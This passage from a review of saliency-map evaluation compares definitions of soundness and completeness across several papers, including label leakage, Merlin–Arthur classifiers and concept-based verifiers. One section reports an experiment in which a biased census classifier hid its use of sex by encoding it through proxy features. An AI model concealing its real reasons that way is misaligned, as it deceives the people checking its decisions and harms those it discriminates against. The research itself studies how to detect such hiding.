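In the proof, shuffling makes any given interval a random sample of the contributions. On average the contributions favour the correct label, and a Chernoff bound shows that the chance that a sample of size L favours the wrong label shrinks exponentially with γ²L. Completeness requires only one interval to favour the correct label, but soundness requires every interval to do so. Gupta and colleagues therefore add up the failure probabilities of all the intervals, which is why d appears in the second length.

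The interval lengths are useful mainly as growth rates. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels. For an input with that many coordinates and a δ of 1%, a standard form of the bound (Hoeffding's inequality) with the paper's limit of 10/√d requires intervals of about 300,000 coordinates for soundness, even at the largest possible margin. That is longer than the input. A limit of 2/√d would reduce the required length to about 500.

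The theorem depends on the intervals being long as well as unbroken. A single negative coordinate is an interval of length 1, and it certifies −1. The mask search has no minimum size, and the third term of its objective pushes toward smaller masks.

The shuffling is the biggest obstacle to applying the result to images. It scatters the evidence for the wrong label, so a long interval can't include much of it without also including evidence for the right label. In a photograph, related pixels sit together. If we rearrange the eight contributions as 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, the last four add up to −0.3, so an interval of length 4 certifies −1. A photograph of a zebra next to an elephant is much closer to this arrangement than to a shuffled one.

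The theorem doesn't cover gray patterns. In a linear sum, a coordinate set to zero contributes nothing, so the layout of the hidden coordinates can't carry a signal the way the outline of a balloon can. The theorem does show that smoothness can limit how selectively a map highlights evidence. Only the experiments provide evidence on whether smoothness also helps with gray patterns.

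## How does the proposal compare with other ways of testing explanations?

Gupta and colleagues studied methods that explain a single answer of a trained model by pointing to parts of the input. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) mentions two other families. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a network. Self-explaining networks give a justification with each prediction.

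A heat map necessarily leaves out most of what the network computes. In *Beyond Faithfulness*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) conclude that full faithfulness to the network isn't a productive goal for saliency methods. They propose choosing a method by nine properties, such as its computing cost, whether it gives the same map when run twice, and how many features it marks as important. One property, "perceptual correspondence", is close to soundness. It requires the strength of the signal in a map to match the network's confidence, so a network that guesses at random should get a map that looks random. But this property concerns how the map looks to a person, while Gupta and colleagues measure how the network responds to the masked input.

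### One map, or one for each label?

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (*Don't be fooled*, 2023) proved that a map made for one label can make that label look more likely than it is, a problem they call label leakage. Such a map gives low scores to features that count against the label, so those features are missing from the top-ranked ones. Suppose a hospital discharge summary contains "pt denies chest pain" and the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation omits "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

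Leakage is worst when the saliency method is given the correct label. A selection of features can then predict the label better, on average, than the full input does, because the selection carries information about the answer. This can't happen if the selection depends only on the input, because no prediction made from the input, or from part of it, has a better expected log-likelihood than the true label probabilities given the full input.

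A map based on the network's predicted label avoids leaking the correct one, but it can still exaggerate the prediction for a particular input. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a clinician who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model puts the risk of death at 52%, but the highlights leave out the reassuring details, some of which might have changed the patient's care.

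The soundness score penalizes this kind of exaggeration, but it can miss milder cases because it averages over the whole insertion curve. Suppose a network gives readmission a probability of 0.55 on the full text. As the words are added in ranked order, the probability is 0.2 for the first 40% of the words, 0.8 for the next 40% and 0.55 for the rest. The insertion score is 0.51, so soundness is a perfect 1, although anyone who reads only the top half of the words will think readmission is very likely.

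Jethani and colleagues' solution is a single map that preserves the whole distribution over labels. Their "distribution-aware" methods prefer features that keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence small:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log[p(y)/q(y)],

where p holds the label probabilities given the full input and q those given only the kept features. This also gives some protection against persuasive maps for wrong labels. Probabilities add up to one, so a masked input can give "frog" 0.71 only by reducing "bird" from 0.99 to at most 0.29, which greatly increases the divergence.

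They tested seven label-specific methods and three distribution-aware ones on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. They scored the maps with a separate network trained on inputs with randomly hidden features, which makes the evaluation extrinsic in Gupta and colleagues' terms. On all three datasets, many of the label-specific methods did better with some of the features than with all of them when they were given the correct label, while the distribution-aware methods mostly didn't.

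The advantage was much smaller when the label-specific methods used the predicted label. The score here is an average log-likelihood, so values closer to zero are better:

| | Best distribution-aware method | Best label-specific method |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.068 | −0.069 |
| Retinal photographs | −1.400 | −1.443 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.618 | −0.614 |

Only the difference on retinal photographs clearly exceeds the margin of error. Jethani and colleagues had proved that the best possible map for this score is distribution-aware, but their practical methods don't optimize the score directly.

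The choice therefore depends mostly on what the map is for. A single map is easier to read and represents the network's uncertainty, but it can't show which pixels support "elephant" and which support "zebra". Jethani and colleagues accept that label-specific maps are useful for some questions, such as which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop bacteria from growing. But they warn that anyone who reads the map for one label should also look at the maps for all the others, which may be unrealistic.

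Gupta and colleagues' test could do part of that work in advance by checking a method's maps for every label. It can't guarantee that the map for a particular patient is sound, because the published score is an average. Gupta and colleagues also consider using a single map for all labels a form of "cheating" on soundness, while Jethani and colleagues recommend such a map.

Both approaches are limited by their use of rankings. Suppose that two features predict the answer perfectly together but poorly apart, while a third predicts it almost perfectly alone. The third is the best single feature, but the other two are the best pair. No ranking can select both the best single feature and the best pair, so even an ideal method has to compromise when the score averages over sets of all sizes.

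### Training the classifier to resist misleading evidence

Gupta and colleagues used the classifier as it was, although a classifier that gives "frog" 0.71 on a masked photograph of a bird is unreliable for judging evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues train a more reliable classifier, called Arthur, which receives only a few selected features of each input. One selector, Merlin, picks features that lead Arthur to the correct class, while an adversary, Morgana, picks features that lead Arthur to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which selector supplied the features and may answer "Don't know!".

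Without an adversary, Arthur and Merlin can develop a code. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and islands. If Merlin shows the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, Arthur can classify every picture correctly from features that are unrelated to the class. Morgana, the adversary, can exploit this code by showing the sky from a picture of a boat, which leads Arthur to classify it as an island. Training against Morgana therefore pushes Arthur and Merlin toward features that distinguish the classes.

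In this system, completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the right answer on Merlin's features, and soundness is the probability that Morgana's features don't lead Arthur to a wrong class. Call the two error rates ε_c and ε_s, each taken for the class where it is higher. Wäldchen and colleagues use them to bound the average precision of Merlin's features, which is the chance that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class. For two classes,

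precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B].

Here B measures how unequal the classes are in size, α compares Morgana's success at finding persuasive features with Merlin's, and κ measures how much more some features cluster in a few inputs of one class than in the other class.

If both error rates are 5% and the other three quantities are 1, precision is at least 0.90. If κ is 10 instead, the lower bound drops to about 0.60.

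Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with a dataset of fish and fruit. The first class has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six fruits. The second has six pictures with one fruit each and one picture with six fish. Any particular fish appears once in each class, so that fish alone doesn't indicate the class. Merlin can still use fish to signal the first class and fruit to signal the second, and this works for six of the seven pictures in each class. Here κ is 6, so low error rates don't imply that the features are informative.

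Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, the only general limit on κ is about 2^d for a picture with d pixels, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that exploiting a large κ would be computationally hard for Merlin. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the calculated bound, which assumed that κ and α were modest, always stayed below the measured precision. The bound was close to the measured precision for large masks but far too low for very small ones.

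They also tested whether a biased classifier could hide its bias. Using census data, they trained the system to accept only men, allowed Merlin to show one feature per person and penalized it for showing "sex". When training ignored soundness, Merlin signalled sex in code, showing "education" for men and "hours per week" for women. When training required soundness, Merlin went back to showing "sex". A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the system no longer discriminated successfully.

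This is stronger evidence than a good insertion score, because hiding the real reason measurably hurt performance. But Wäldchen and colleagues had removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the dataset. Both correlate strongly with sex and would have let Merlin signal it indirectly.

The method also works poorly on large photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the selectors choose concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how well each phrase in a fixed vocabulary fits the picture. Merlin and Morgana then each select 32 phrases. COCOLogic, one of the test sets, combines everyday photographs with logical rules about their contents.

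| | Completeness, pixels | Soundness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

The pixel results on CIFAR-100 also show that soundness means little by itself, because a classifier that often answers "Don't know!" is hard to mislead.

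Some of the improvement must come from the concepts themselves. A nonlinear classifier that used similar concepts without Merlin or Morgana reached 79.3% on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet such classifiers did slightly better than the new system.

The adversary doesn't prevent the system from learning misleading patterns in the training data. In an experiment with artificial scenes, some features predicted the class during training but not in the final test. When every training scene had this flaw, accuracy dropped by 5.2 percentage points for the new system and 3.7 for the nonlinear classifier without an adversary. When 5% of the training scenes lacked the flaw, the drops were 0.7 and 2.3 points, respectively.

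Turan and colleagues use the precision bound only as motivation and don't measure it. Their explanations also depend on whether CLIP has identified the concepts correctly, a problem that doesn't arise when explanations use pixels.

### The same words for different things

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, also call their two measures soundness and completeness, but they compare features instead of labels. Let A be the features to which a map gives a positive score, and I the features that carry information the network uses. Then:

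- **Soundness** is the share of the map's total score that falls on features in I.
- **Completeness** is the share of the information in I that belongs to features in A.

Suppose a map gives three pixels scores of 5, 3 and 2. The network uses the first pixel, which carries 6 units of information, and a fourth pixel that the map missed, which carries 4. Soundness is 5/10 = 0.5 and completeness is 6/10 = 0.6.

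These measures depend on the sizes of the pixel scores, unlike those of Gupta and colleagues. Li and colleagues point out that a ranking test can't distinguish pixel scores of 1, 2 and 3 from scores of 1, 1.1 and 100, although the second map gives the last feature much more weight relative to the others.

Because nobody knows I, the set of informative features, Li and colleagues estimate soundness by adding features in ranked order and checking whether the network's accuracy rises. If a batch of features barely raises accuracy, they count it as uninformative. This assumes that accuracy rises only when the network gets more information from the features it uses. The assumption would fail if a mask's outline suggested the right label.

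Li and colleagues showed a similar problem in tests that retrain the network on altered pictures. When they hid 70% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 picture, mostly in the center, a retrained network reached an accuracy of 66%. When they also hid a small region at the edge, whose position depended on the label, accuracy rose to 88% because the network had learned to read the label from that position. Li and colleagues' own measures avoid retraining, but they use the correct label for each picture, so they wouldn't test a method's map for "frog" on a photograph of a bird.

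Jia, Saowakon and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reject pixel scores altogether, partly because of a theorem. They prove that no method can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Specificity:** Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity (b), a score of zero for ignored inputs.
- **Additivity:** the scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.
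- **Sum-to-output completeness:** the scores add up to the output minus the output on the baseline.
- **Baseline invariance:** two baselines with the same output give the same ranking of inputs.

The proof uses the function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ at the point (1, 0), where F is 1. F is 0 at both baselines, (−1, −1) and (1, 1). From the first baseline, x₁ rises by 2 and x₂ rises by 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. From the second, x₁ doesn't change and x₂ falls by 1, so the scores are 0 and 1. Both pairs add up to 1, but x₁ ranks above x₂ in the first pair and below it in the second. An earlier theorem in game theory extends this conflict to every method that meets the first three conditions.

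The result doesn't rule out a method that scores perfectly on the tests by Gupta and colleagues, because those tests require neither additivity nor sum-to-output completeness. But it raises a related question about their gray canvas, which is also an arbitrary reference point.

Jia and colleagues call an explanation sound if it is a set of values inside a system that fully determines the system's output. If one model turns a patient's records into a few findings, such as abdominal pain, and another calculates a cancer risk from those findings alone, the findings are a sound explanation of the risk. An ordinary heat map doesn't qualify, because the network also used the pixels that the map leaves out.

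By this definition, the complete input is always a sound explanation, so the difficulty is making the explanation short enough to understand. Jia and colleagues reduced a pancreatic cancer model from 5,427 features to 83. Its AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it, fell only from 0.834 to 0.826. Clinicians can see from the list what the model can use, but not which of the 83 features mattered most for a particular patient.

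| | What "sound" means | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Maps for improbable labels don't get high insertion scores | A map for every label |
| Wäldchen and colleagues | An adversary's features rarely lead to a wrong class | A specially trained classifier |
| Li and colleagues | The map's scores fall on features the network uses | An estimate of which features those are |
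| Jia and colleagues | The explanation fully determines the output | A system that uses only that information |

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, found another problem with formal conditions on pixel scores. They considered methods that satisfy sum-to-output completeness, specificity and a slightly stronger form of additivity. If the network is smooth, the scores from any such method equal those of Gradient × Input, measured from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear network. If the method's scores also change only gradually with the network, the remainder has an upper limit. This limit grows with the number of inputs, so for a photograph it is loose unless the network is almost linear.

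### Newer tests and the use of the 2022 scores

The choice of replacement pixels can also determine which saliency method scores best on a test. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared three ways of altering features in images, sound recordings and brain signals: setting them to zero, filling them in from their neighbors, and replacing them with values from an adversarial copy, which is a version of the input slightly altered to increase the network's error.

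In all six settings, the adversarial replacement led to a different "most faithful" saliency method than either of the other two replacements. Those two led to the same method in four settings. A ranking of methods on a gray canvas, such as Gupta and colleagues', might therefore change with another replacement.

Hsieh and colleagues tested the replacements on random maps. Altering a random map's top-ranked features should do about as much damage as altering its bottom-ranked ones, and the adversarial replacement generally came closest to this. It also gave the most consistent rankings of methods in 30 of 48 comparisons, though in only 5 of the 9 that used images. These results are encouraging, but changing a pixel to increase the error tests where the network is vulnerable, which may differ from what it relied on for its original answer.

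In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether saliency maps highlight what a network has learned or just what stands out. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In a second version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, and in a third version, none did.

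The networks used the watermark as a clue. Those trained with the informative watermark had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The heat maps barely reflected this reliance. Across five gradient and backpropagation methods, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance the maps gave that area. Whether the watermark had been informative or evenly spread during training explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector also highlighted the watermark.

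This is strong evidence against using these maps to discover what a network has learned, but weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent individual answers. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when one appeared, so the watermark affected some of their answers, and a faithful map should show that effect.

Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the pixel scores and didn't test methods that search for masks, so their results don't show how such methods would score on soundness. But if maps mostly follow bright areas and edges, they will look much the same for every label, and could score well on soundness for that reason alone.

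The 2022 scores don't appear to have become a standard test. Taimeskhanov and Garreau mention them in one sentence, as metrics for two new "axioms", but use a different measure in their main analysis. Hsieh and colleagues and Clark and colleagues also rely on other measures. These few papers aren't enough to tell how often other researchers have used the scores.
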